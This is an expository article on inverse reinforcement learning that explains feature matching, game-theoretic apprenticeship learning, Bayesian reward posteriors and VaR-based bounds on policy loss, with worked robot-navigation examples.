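# Safe and sample-efficient inverse reinforcement learning

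## What is inferred from demonstrations and what can go wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The learner observes a demonstrator, which can be a person or a system, and infers a reward function that scores states or actions. It assumes that the demonstrator pursues a high total score. The learner then acts on the reward function it has inferred. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the name also covers the family of methods for solving the problem.

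Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by an engineer, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than assigning weights to these factors, which Abbeel and Ng said they did not trust themselves to do even though both could drive competently.

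The problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal and derived three algorithms for picking one. It identified the large number of such functions as the key issue. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Russell noticed in 1998 that this difficulty remains even if the learner knows the optimal behaviour perfectly.

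The main alternative to inferring a reward is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated state-action pairs. Brown's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes cloning as learning how the demonstrator acted without learning why. The demonstrator's reasons matter most in situations that nobody demonstrated, which is also where inferring them wrongly causes harm.

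### States, policies and returns

Nearly all of this work models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a distribution S₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

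A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, what matters is the expected return:

V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

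A few demonstrations are not enough to infer a separate reward for every state, so most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. In driving, one feature might be 1 whenever the car has just collided and another might be 1 whenever it is in the middle lane. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights, the weighted sum is R(s) = w·φ(s). The assumption is less restrictive than it looks because the features can be complicated functions of the state, but someone still has to supply them.

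This form of reward has a convenient consequence. Let the feature expectations of a policy be the discounted amount of each feature that it is expected to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Then V(π, R) = w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected return whatever the weights are. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations without knowing the weights, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrated trajectories.

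### Why so many rewards fit

The inverse problem is to find the reward function a demonstrator was pursuing, given a set of demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls this problem "inherently ill-posed". The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists this all-zero reward among the explanations that always fit. In a task that never ends, any constant reward also makes every policy optimal.

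Ruling out constant reward functions does not help much. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the demonstrator's best policy unchanged but makes the policy loss ten times larger. Policy loss is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy in question, both under the same reward function, and most guarantees in this field bound it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rescaling can make any non-zero loss arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero. They fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. Infinitely many reward functions are still possible, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) stresses that this is true however many demonstrations the learner has. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions under which the demonstrator's behaviour would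 be optimal.

In practice, the harm comes from missing information about places the demonstrator never went. For example, a robot at a fork can take a short route with two ordinary steps and one red tile, or a long route with six ordinary steps. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and the red tile has a reward of −c, where c is unknown. Both routes are short and then end, so no discount is needed. The features count ordinary steps and red tiles, so the feature expectations are (2, 1) for the short route and (6, 0) for the long one. With weights (−1, −c), the returns are −2 − c and −6, which are equal when c = 4.

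Suppose a demonstrator who never errs takes the long route at this fork. The learner can conclude only that c is at least 4, so c could be 5 or 5,000. If the demonstrator instead starts in another room and never has to choose between red and ordinary tiles, the learner finds out nothing about c. It may then settle on a reward under which untried actions look excellent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes penalizing rewards that make state–action pairs absent from the demonstrations appear optimal.

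Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and under strict optimality a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Most probabilistic methods therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value times a rationality coefficient β:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If we treat the fork as a single choice and the red tile subtracts 1 from the return, the short route is better by 3. The demonstrator then takes it about 95% of the time at β = 1, 57% at β = 0.1, and half the time at β = 0. A wrong turn is therefore weak evidence about the reward, no longer a contradiction. Brown cites experiments in which this model predicted human actions well.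 However, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the learner has to fix either the reward scale or β by assumption.

### Pricing the red tile

A learner with a model of the demonstrator and prior beliefs about rewards can compute a posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir first proposed this for IRL. Suppose that after one demonstration, the posterior assigns probability 0.9 to a red-tile penalty of 1 and 0.1 to a penalty of 20. The two routes then compare as follows.

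| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Return if red costs 1 (probability 0.9) | −3 | −6 |
| Return if red costs 20 (probability 0.1) | −22 | −6 |
| Policy loss if red costs 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy loss if red costs 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Mean policy loss | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.95-VaR of policy loss | 16 | 3 |
| CVaR of policy loss, worst tenth | 16 | 3 |

The short route is better on average, since 0.1 × 16 is less than 0.9 × 3. A robot that minimises mean loss therefore crosses the red tile, and one time in ten it incurs a loss of 16.

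Value-at-risk (VaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the level that a loss stays at or below with a chosen probability. Formally, the α-VaR of a loss Z is the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) is at least α. The short route has a loss of 0 with probability 0.9, which is below 0.95, so its 0.95-VaR is the next possible value, 16. The long route's loss never exceeds 3.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst chosen fraction of cases. For the short route the worst tenth consists entirely of cases where red costs 20, hence 16. The two measures agree here, but only because of the numbers chosen. Lower the probability of the expensive tile from 0.1 to 0.04 and the short route's 0.95-VaR drops to 0, although a loss of 16 is still perfectly possible. Its CVaR over the worst tenth is 6.4, still more than double the long route's 3. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020),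 in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR partly for this reason: VaR ignores how bad things get beyond the cut-off. (They apply both measures to returns, where low is bad, so their signs run opposite to the ones here.)

The scale of the reward can also change a risk-averse learner's decision. If the absolute weights have to sum to 1, as in Brown and Niekum's convention, every loss in the cheap case is divided by 2 and every loss in the expensive case by 21. The long route's possible loss becomes 1.5 and the short route's becomes about 0.76, so the short route now has the lower 0.95-VaR, even though nothing about the world has changed. The table instead holds the cost of an ordinary step at 1 under both hypotheses, so a loss of 16 is equivalent to sixteen extra steps. That choice of unit seems natural for this robot.

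The fork is a simplified version of a navigation task in Brown and Niekum's paper. Their agent sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells and must generalise to a second starting point. The demonstration shows that red is worse than white but not by how much. The most likely reward function makes red only slightly worse, and the policy based on it takes the greater risk. When Brown and Niekum instead adjusted the policy one state at a time to lower its 0.99-VaR, it avoided the red cells.

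### Three meanings of "safe"

Authors in this field use "safe" for properties that a single policy can have or lack independently.

One sense of safety is a small policy loss with high probability, which the last rows of the table measure. Brown's similar definition applies to the algorithm, which is safe if it provides a measure of confidence in the correctness of its output. Such an algorithm can return a poor policy, as long as it also reports that the loss could be large. Brown and Niekum describe a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations to lift patients out of bed. It would use such a report to request more demonstrations before working with a patient.

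Safety can also mean that the policy violates no constraint, which is a limit on behaviour that must hold whatever the reward. If the red tile is the top of a staircase, the robot may need to keep off it always, even though the short route has a low mean loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety "is not merely another reward term", since a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and a smooth penalty may fail to represent it. Satisfying the constraints does not guarantee a small loss, however, since a robot that never leaves its charging dock will probably violate none of them but will also fail to do its task.

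Harm during learning is another separate problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of its field as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Inferring a reward function from recorded demonstrations hurts nobody, but the learner then has to find a policy that does well under the inferred reward. If it does so by trial and error on a physical robot, the robot may crash many times before the learner finds a policy with an excellent bound on its loss. Brown concedes that even a robot with perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's reward would face this problem.

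### What the learner spends

"Sample-efficient" is equally ambiguous, because a learner can reduce its use of demonstrations, queries, environment transitions and computation together, or reduce one by using more of another. Demonstrations take up the demonstrator's time, and some tasks need a skilled demonstrator. A query is a question put to the demonstrator, such as what to do in a particular state or which of two trajectories is better. It usually takes less effort than a full demonstration, but the demonstrator must be available to answer. Environment transitions are single steps taken in the world or in a simulator. Simulated steps are easy to collect, while steps on hardware take time, wear out the equipment and risk harm during learning. Computation takes none of the demonstrator's time, but a method that needs too much of it can't be run.

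The number of demonstrations an algorithm needs doesn't determine how much computation or how many environment transitions it needs. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the demonstrations only once, to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations. It then repeatedly proposes a reward function, finds the best policy for it, and compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which takes computation and, if the transition function is unknown, may also take many transitions. Brown's dissertation centers on a similar trade-off. Its Bayesian method needs very few demonstrations but has to solve an MDP for each candidate reward. Brown later reduces the computation by having a person rank the demonstrations from worse to better, which requires additional human effort.

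Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to reach a stated accuracy. It means little unless the author says whether the data are counted in demonstrations, queries or transitions.

### Every reward, or most of the posterior

A bound on loss also needs a statement of which reward functions it covers. Abbeel and Ng's covers all of them, within a class. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then for every weight vector whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

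|w·μ(π) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)‖₂ ≤ ε

The learner doesn't need to identify the true reward weights. The inequality compares the learner's policy with the demonstrator's, so it bounds the policy loss only if the demonstrator was optimal. Because the learner estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations from finitely many trajectories, the guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any reward in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled demonstrations, the policy's return is no more than ε below the demonstrator's.

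Brown and Niekum object to such broad worst-case bounds because the reward function that sets the bound may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations. In the robot example, suppose the demonstrator takes the long route, (6, 0), and the learner takes the short one, (2, 1). Among weights whose absolute values sum to 1, the learner's largest possible shortfall is 4, and the weights that produce it are (1, 0). Under that reward, red tiles are harmless and ordinary steps are rewarded, so the learner falls short only because it took fewer steps.

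A guarantee over a posterior gives little weight to reward functions that are improbable given the demonstrations. A 0.95-VaR of 3 for the long route means that reward functions carrying at least 95% of the posterior probability give a loss of 3 or less. The demonstrations are fixed, and the probability is over reward functions. If many robots face a fork where the red tile has a penalty of 1 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, the robots that take the short route lose 1.6 on average, but any of them whose tile has a penalty of 20 loses much more.

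It also depends on the prior and the model of the demonstrator. If the true penalty for the red tile is 500 but the prior gave zero probability to penalties above 20, the short route loses 496 and the numbers in the table stay the same. Brown, Niekum and Petrik say that their method, which chooses policies by posterior CVaR, "does not guarantee safety". It protects only against the uncertainty about the reward that the learner's posterior represents.

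## Guaranteeing performance under every possible reward

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee uses neither a prior nor a model of the demonstrator, so errors in either cannot invalidate it. Once the learner's feature expectations match the demonstrator's, their expected returns are equal under any weights, even if the demonstrator chose every route at random. The only real assumption about the reward is that it is a weighted sum of the features.

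### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. The simpler is the projection algorithm, in which μ_D denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ̄ denotes the learner's current point in the same space.

1. Start with any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_D − μ̄. Stop if the length of this vector, t = ‖μ_D − μ̄‖₂, is at most ε.
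3. Find the best policy for the reward R(s) = w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations, move μ̄ to the point on it closest to μ_D, and return to step 2.

The weights in step 2 are positive for features the learner collects too little of and negative for features it collects too much of. Step 3 finds a policy that corrects the imbalance, usually by too much, and step 4 averages it with the earlier ones. To act on the final average, the learner uses a mixed policy. At the start of each run, it draws one of the policies it has found, with probability equal to that policy's share of the average, and follows it until the run ends.

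In the robot's fork example, the short route has feature expectations (2, 1) and the long route has (6, 0). If the demonstrator takes the short route on half of their runs, μ_D = (4, 0.5). A learner that starts with the long route computes w = (4, 0.5) − (6, 0) = (−2, 0.5). Under these weights the short route returns −3.5 and the long one −12, so the learner adds the short route. The midpoint of the two routes' feature expectations is exactly μ_D, so t is 0 and the algorithm stops. If the true penalty for the red tile is c, the demonstrator and the learner both average a return of −4 − 0.5c, whether c is 5 or 5,000.

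During training, the learner used a reward function that rewards the robot for stepping on red tiles. This is harmless here because the guarantee depends only on the feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, so reusing them in a different building could make the robot behave badly.

The mixed policy's guarantee also holds only on average over runs, and the final mixture can still give some probability to the arbitrary policy from step 1. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could instead inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. At least one comes within ε of the demonstrator under the true reward, and the person needs to inspect at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to turn any mixed policy into a single stationary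 policy that, in each state, takes each action as often as the mixture does on average. The paper's linear-programming method ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods.

Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the max-margin version, differs only in how it chooses the weights. It picks the weights that give the demonstrator the largest lead over every policy found so far, and stops when no weights of length 1 or less give a lead above ε. A support vector machine performs the same optimisation to separate two sets of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner's policies, while the learner searches for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the demonstrator's. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives a better theoretical convergence rate for the max-margin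 version, although the projection version did slightly better in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld runs.

### Why the algorithm stops

The demonstrator's own policy is one of the candidates in step 3, so the winning policy goes at least as far in the direction w as μ_D does. Moving towards it therefore brings μ̄ closer to μ_D. Abbeel and Ng assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1, and show that as long as t is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²). Since t starts at no more than √k/(1−γ), the number of rounds is at most

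n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

Every round requires solving a complete MDP, so the number of rounds matters. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way of minimising a convex function. The known analysis of that method removes the logarithm from the formula. The paper also proposed a variant that takes probability away from bad policies added in earlier rounds. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), though the constant depends on the geometry of the problem. The variant converged faster than the original on a 5×5 grid and in a driving simulator.

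### Counting the demonstrations

The learner estimates μ_D by averaging over m demonstrations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent values between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m).

Multiplying a feature expectation by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies to each of the k features. Adding up the k failure probabilities gives at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m) for the chance that any estimate is off by more than τ. Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for this error and leave the other half for the algorithm's stopping test. Keeping the total distance below ε/2 requires each feature to be accurate to ε/(2√k), hence τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). Setting the failure probability to δ and solving for m gives

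m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

With this many demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's PAC guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled demonstrations.

For 8 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 16/0.01 = 1,600 and the logarithm is ln 320 ≈ 5.77, so the learner needs about 9,230 demonstrations. The target ε = 1 is loose, since the largest possible shortfall between two policies at this discount is 10. Halving ε quadruples the number of demonstrations. Each demonstration must also be long enough to make the discounted remainder negligible, which takes about 70 steps for an error of 0.01.

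These counts are sufficient but not necessary, and experiments have needed far fewer. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128×128 grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. At the same relative accuracy, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, yet a few were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance. They used a single two-minute demonstration and 30 rounds in their driving simulator. Brown and Niekum later found Bayesian bounds two to three orders of magnitude tighter than Hoeffding-type ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a faster rate for a different measure of imitation error.

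The driving experiment also shows that matching the demonstrator under every reward makes the learned policy only about as safe as the demonstrator. One author drove in five styles, including "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced all five. For the nasty style, the feature expectation for collisions was 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy.

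### A game between the policy and the reward

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) keeps the lower limit on the learner's performance and removes the upper one. It treats the problem as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ and an opponent chooses reward weights w, with the learner's lead over the demonstrator as the payoff:

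v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_D ]

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. This assumes we know the sign of every feature, so that more of any feature is never worse. Designers can often arrange this, for example by using "distance from collision" instead of "collision".

The learner can always at least match the demonstrator. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then answer with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's, so v\* is never negative.

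The value v\* can be positive. Suppose a demonstrator hesitates at the fork and takes eight ordinary steps and crosses one red tile. The learner knows that both steps and red tiles are bad but not how bad. The long route has six steps and no red tile, so it saves two steps and one tile. It beats the demonstrator by 2 if only steps matter, by 1 if only red tiles matter, and by an amount in between if both do. Mixing in the short route can't raise the minimum above 1, so v\* is 1. The projection algorithm would have tried to match the demonstrator's eight steps and one red tile, whereas this learner does better by at least 1 under every allowed reward, without learning how bad a red tile is compared with a step.

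Solving the game directly is impractical because the learner has a separate option for every deterministic policy, so Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm. It starts with equal weights on all k features and runs for T rounds. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights and compares its feature expectations with the demonstrator's. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by a factor below 1, which is smaller the further the learner is ahead on that feature, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This shifts weight to the features on which the learner lags, so they count for more in choosing the next policy. The final mixed policy gives all T policies equal probability. Its return is at least the demonstrator's plus v\* minus ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ over the demonstrations.

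If the learner solves each MDP exactly and the features capture the reward exactly, the theorem requires

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ = ε/3

The factor k has gone from both formulas and only its logarithm remains. For the demonstrations, the reason is simple. Abbeel and Ng measure the total distance between two vectors, and small errors in k features add up. Syed and Schapire only need the largest single error to be small. Putting numbers into both sets of formulas, with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, gives:

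| | 8 features | 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | 9,200 | 100,500 |
| Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire | 10,400 | 14,100 |
| Rounds, Abbeel and Ng | 25,800 | 260,000 |
| Rounds, Syed and Schapire | 8,400 | 16,800 |

With 8 features, the newer theorem requires slightly more demonstrations, because dividing ε by 3 multiplies the number required by nine. Its advantage appears as the number of features grows. Syed and Schapire believed their smaller demonstration count also holds for the projection algorithm, and claimed an improvement only in the number of rounds.

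Their driving experiments used three features: speed, collisions and driving off the road. When the demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second, the projection algorithm's policy also had 1.1, while the game-theoretic algorithm's had 0.5. A deliberately bad demonstrator had 2.23 collisions per second and kept driving off the road. The projection algorithm copied both behaviours exactly, while the game-theoretic algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. It learned the same behaviour without a demonstrator, which the method allows if μ_D is set to zero.

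In that last case, safety depends entirely on the signs being correct. If a designer labels a feature as good when it is bad, the true reward lies outside the class and the guarantee no longer applies. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both it and its negative. This adds little to the counts, since they grow with ln k. But doing it for every feature forces v\* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

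Missing features are a problem in both versions. Suppose the best allowed weights still give a reward that is off by 0.05 in the worst state. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, this error uses up 2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 1 of the allowance ε. If ε = 1, nothing is left for sampling error, so no number of demonstrations is enough. "Every possible reward" therefore means every reward that the chosen features can express exactly or nearly.

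Both theorems also assume that the learner knows the transition function. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate it from the demonstrations by sending the learner to a "dead state" whenever it tries something the demonstrator rarely did. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with the cube of the number of states.

### The worst reward for a given policy

The same reasoning can test a policy from any source, including one that a person wrote by hand. Let d = μ_D − μ(π) be the gap between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the policy's. The shortfall under weights w is w·d, and Brown and Niekum ask how large it can get when the absolute weights sum to 1:

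w·d ≤ Σ |wᵢ||dᵢ| ≤ max |dᵢ| · Σ |wᵢ| = max |dᵢ|

An opponent can reach this limit by putting all the weight on the feature with the largest gap, with the same sign as the gap. The worst-case shortfall is therefore the largest single feature gap. It is never larger than the straight-line distance in Abbeel and Ng's bound, and it is an upper bound on the policy loss if the demonstrator is optimal.

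For example, suppose the features are time in the left lane, time in the right lane and collisions. The demonstrator divides their time equally between the lanes and never crashes, so μ_D = (5, 5, 0). A cautious policy drives mostly in the right lane and never crashes, so μ = (1, 9, 0). A reckless policy divides its time between the lanes as the demonstrator does but sometimes hits other cars, so μ = (5, 5, 1.5).

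The cautious policy's gap is (4, −4, 0), so its worst-case shortfall is 4, compared with a straight-line distance of about 5.7. The reckless policy's gap is (0, 0, −1.5), so its worst-case shortfall is 1.5, which makes it the safer policy by this measure.

Under weights most people would find sensible, such as (0.1, 0.1, −0.8), the cautious policy loses nothing and the reckless one loses 1.2. The cautious policy loses 4 only if all the weight is on the left lane and none is on collisions.

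Brown and Niekum saw the same thing in their driving simulator after giving the learner one demonstration of collision-free driving. The worst-case bound was 5.51 for a policy that never crashed but preferred the right lane, 4.11 for one that tried to hit cars, and 1.93 for one that ignored them, so the only policy that avoided collisions ranked last. Even a terrible driver spends little time in collisions, so they produce small gaps, while a harmless lane preference produces a large one.

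### Rewards that nobody believes in

The main objection to the worst-case view, raised by Brown and Niekum, is that the reward that determines the bound may be very improbable. A demonstrator who keeps swerving around other cars has shown that collisions matter, but the bound uses only the total amount of each feature and ignores the choices that produced it. The bound also usually needs a great many trajectories, all of them complete. Brown adds that optimising for the worst case tends to produce overly conservative policies.

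Defenders of the worst-case view can reply that their bound requires no prior. A prior that stopped at 20 failed when the red tile's true penalty was 500, but the worst-case bound of 4 for taking the short route still holds, because the loss of 496 shrinks to about 0.99 once the absolute weights sum to 1. This may not reassure an engineer who measures loss in ordinary steps, because the bound of 4 becomes 2,004 in those units.

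The reply is strongest when the learner has plenty of demonstrations and is free to imitate. The learner can then bring every feature gap close to zero, so no reward the opponent picks, however absurd, can make it do much worse than the demonstrator. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps this performance guarantee and adds a probability distribution over behaviour. With one demonstration, or when the task is to judge a policy that departs from the demonstrator's in harmless ways, the bound can be too loose to use, and ranking policies by it can even put them in the wrong order.

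*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) takes a position between the two sides. Its learner also maximises the worst-case return, but only over rewards that are consistent with the demonstrations. This needs no prior, but deciding which rewards are consistent requires an assumption about how well the demonstrator chooses, which plain feature matching does not need.

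## Bounding the loss with a probability distribution over rewards

If a learner assumes something about how well the demonstrator chooses actions, it can weight each reward function by how well it explains the demonstrations, rather than only sorting reward functions into consistent and inconsistent ones. It can then bound the loss over the reward functions that carry most of the weight. This bound is usually much smaller than the worst-case bound and requires far fewer demonstrations, but it holds only if the learner's assumptions about rewards and demonstrators are right.

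### Weighing the explanations

Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), compute a posterior over them instead of picking one:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

Here D is the set of demonstrated state–action pairs and P(R) is the prior. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that a demonstrator pursuing R would have made those choices. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it is the product of the choice probabilities given earlier, one for each pair (s, a) in D.

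Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state, not on earlier actions. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is not still exploring, since exploratory actions provide little information about the reward. Under these assumptions, the demonstrations can be fragments, or even single choices from unconnected states, which feature matching cannot use.

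Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to red-tile penalties of 1 and 20, and the demonstrator takes the short route at the robot's fork. A demonstrator with β = 0.1 takes this route 57% of the time if the penalty is 1 and 17% of the time if it is 20. The probability that the penalty is 20 therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.17/(0.57 + 0.17), or about 0.23. A second trip along the short route lowers it to 0.08 and a third to 0.02, at which point the short route's 0.95-VaR drops from 16 to 0.

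At β = 1, the first trip alone lowers the probability to about one in eight million. The data are the same, but the learner trusts the demonstrator more. If that first trip was a mistake, the learner becomes almost certain of a false conclusion.

The other assumption is the prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, and a Gaussian or Laplacian one when most states probably have negligible rewards. For tasks with a goal, they suggest a Beta distribution that favours very low and very high rewards. They also show that the original algorithm of Ng and Russell is a special case, which returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the optimal policy is fully specified.

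Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the mean reward, so a learner that only minimizes expected loss needs only the posterior mean. In the earlier table, the red tile's mean cost is 2.9, below the break-even cost of 4, so this policy crosses the tile. The learner needs the whole posterior to calculate that this policy has a one-in-ten chance of losing 16.

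### Sampling by random walk

There is rarely a formula for the posterior. Normalising it would mean adding up the likelihoods of all possible reward functions, and computing each likelihood means solving a planning problem to find Q\*. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling avoids the sum. It takes a random walk through the reward functions, designed so that in the long run the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir call their version PolicyWalk:

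1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible values and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward. If another action is now better in any state, find the new optimal policy.
4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the proposed and current rewards. Move if the proposed one is more probable. Otherwise, move with probability equal to their ratio.
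5. Go back to step 2.

A reward function that is a third as probable as the current one is thus accepted a third of the time. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the normalising constant cancels. Step 3 takes the most computation, but neighbouring reward functions usually have similar optimal policies, so a planner that starts from the old policy can often find the new one in a few improvements.

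The early part of the walk depends on where it started. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in O(|S|² log(1/ε)) steps, where |S| is the number of states, if the largest allowed reward is proportional to 1/|S|. They say this condition is not really a restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the best policy.

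That is true of the policy but not of the posterior. If β stays fixed while the rewards shrink, all actions look almost equally good, so the demonstrations provide little evidence for one reward function over another. The theorem therefore covers fairly flat posteriors. It does not guarantee that the walk converges quickly when the posterior is sharply peaked, as it is with a near-perfect demonstrator.

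### From samples to a bound

Brown and Niekum turned these samples into a bound on policy loss. Their algorithm takes an environment without a reward function, a set of demonstrations and a policy to evaluate, which can come from any source. The user also chooses β (which Brown and Niekum call c), a risk level α and an allowed error probability δ.

1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior by MCMC, keeping the sum of the absolute weights at 1.
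2. For each one, compute the policy loss Zᵢ = V\*(Rᵢ) − V(π, Rᵢ), where V\*(Rᵢ) is the best possible expected return under Rᵢ.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉, where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ.
5. Return the k-th smallest loss.

Step 2 adds little computation. Brown notes in the dissertation that the sampler has already solved the MDP for each sampled reward and can store V\*(Rᵢ). The learner computes the policy's feature expectations μ(π) once, and the policy's return under each sampled reward is then w·μ(π).

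The formula for k allows for the luck of the draw. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the obvious estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the 950th loss, but this comes out too low in about half of all batches of samples. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true VaR, so the number that do has a binomial distribution with mean 950 and standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9. For 95% confidence z is 1.645, and

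k = ⌈950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5⌉ = ⌈960.8⌉ = 961

The algorithm therefore returns the 961st loss, eleven places above the obvious estimate. Brown's dissertation replaces the normal approximation with the binomial distribution, which gives 94.0% confidence for the 961st loss and 95.7% for the 962nd, so the approximation is one place too low.

For the fork, about 900 of the 1,000 sampled reward functions would have a penalty of 1, and about 100 would have a penalty of 20. The short route's sorted losses are then about 900 zeros followed by about 100 sixteens, and the 961st is 16. The long route's sorted losses are about 100 zeros followed by about 900 threes, and the 961st is 3. Both values match the VaR figures in the table.

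If the samples are independent and the posterior is right, the true reward function is one more draw from the same distribution. The chance that its loss is no larger than the k-th smallest of N sampled losses is then at least k/(N + 1), which here is 961/1,001, or 96.0%. Multiplying the two 95% figures would give about 90%, which is too pessimistic.

More computation reduces the sampling error in the bound but not the error from a wrong posterior. With 100,000 samples, k is 95,113, barely above the 95% point, so the bound is almost exactly the posterior's 0.95-VaR.

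### One demonstration on a grid

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids with eight types of terrain. The agent moves in the intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise moves to one side. For each grid, they drew random true weights, computed the optimal policy and recorded 100-step demonstrations from it. The discount factor was 0.9, and β was 100 because the demonstrations were perfect.

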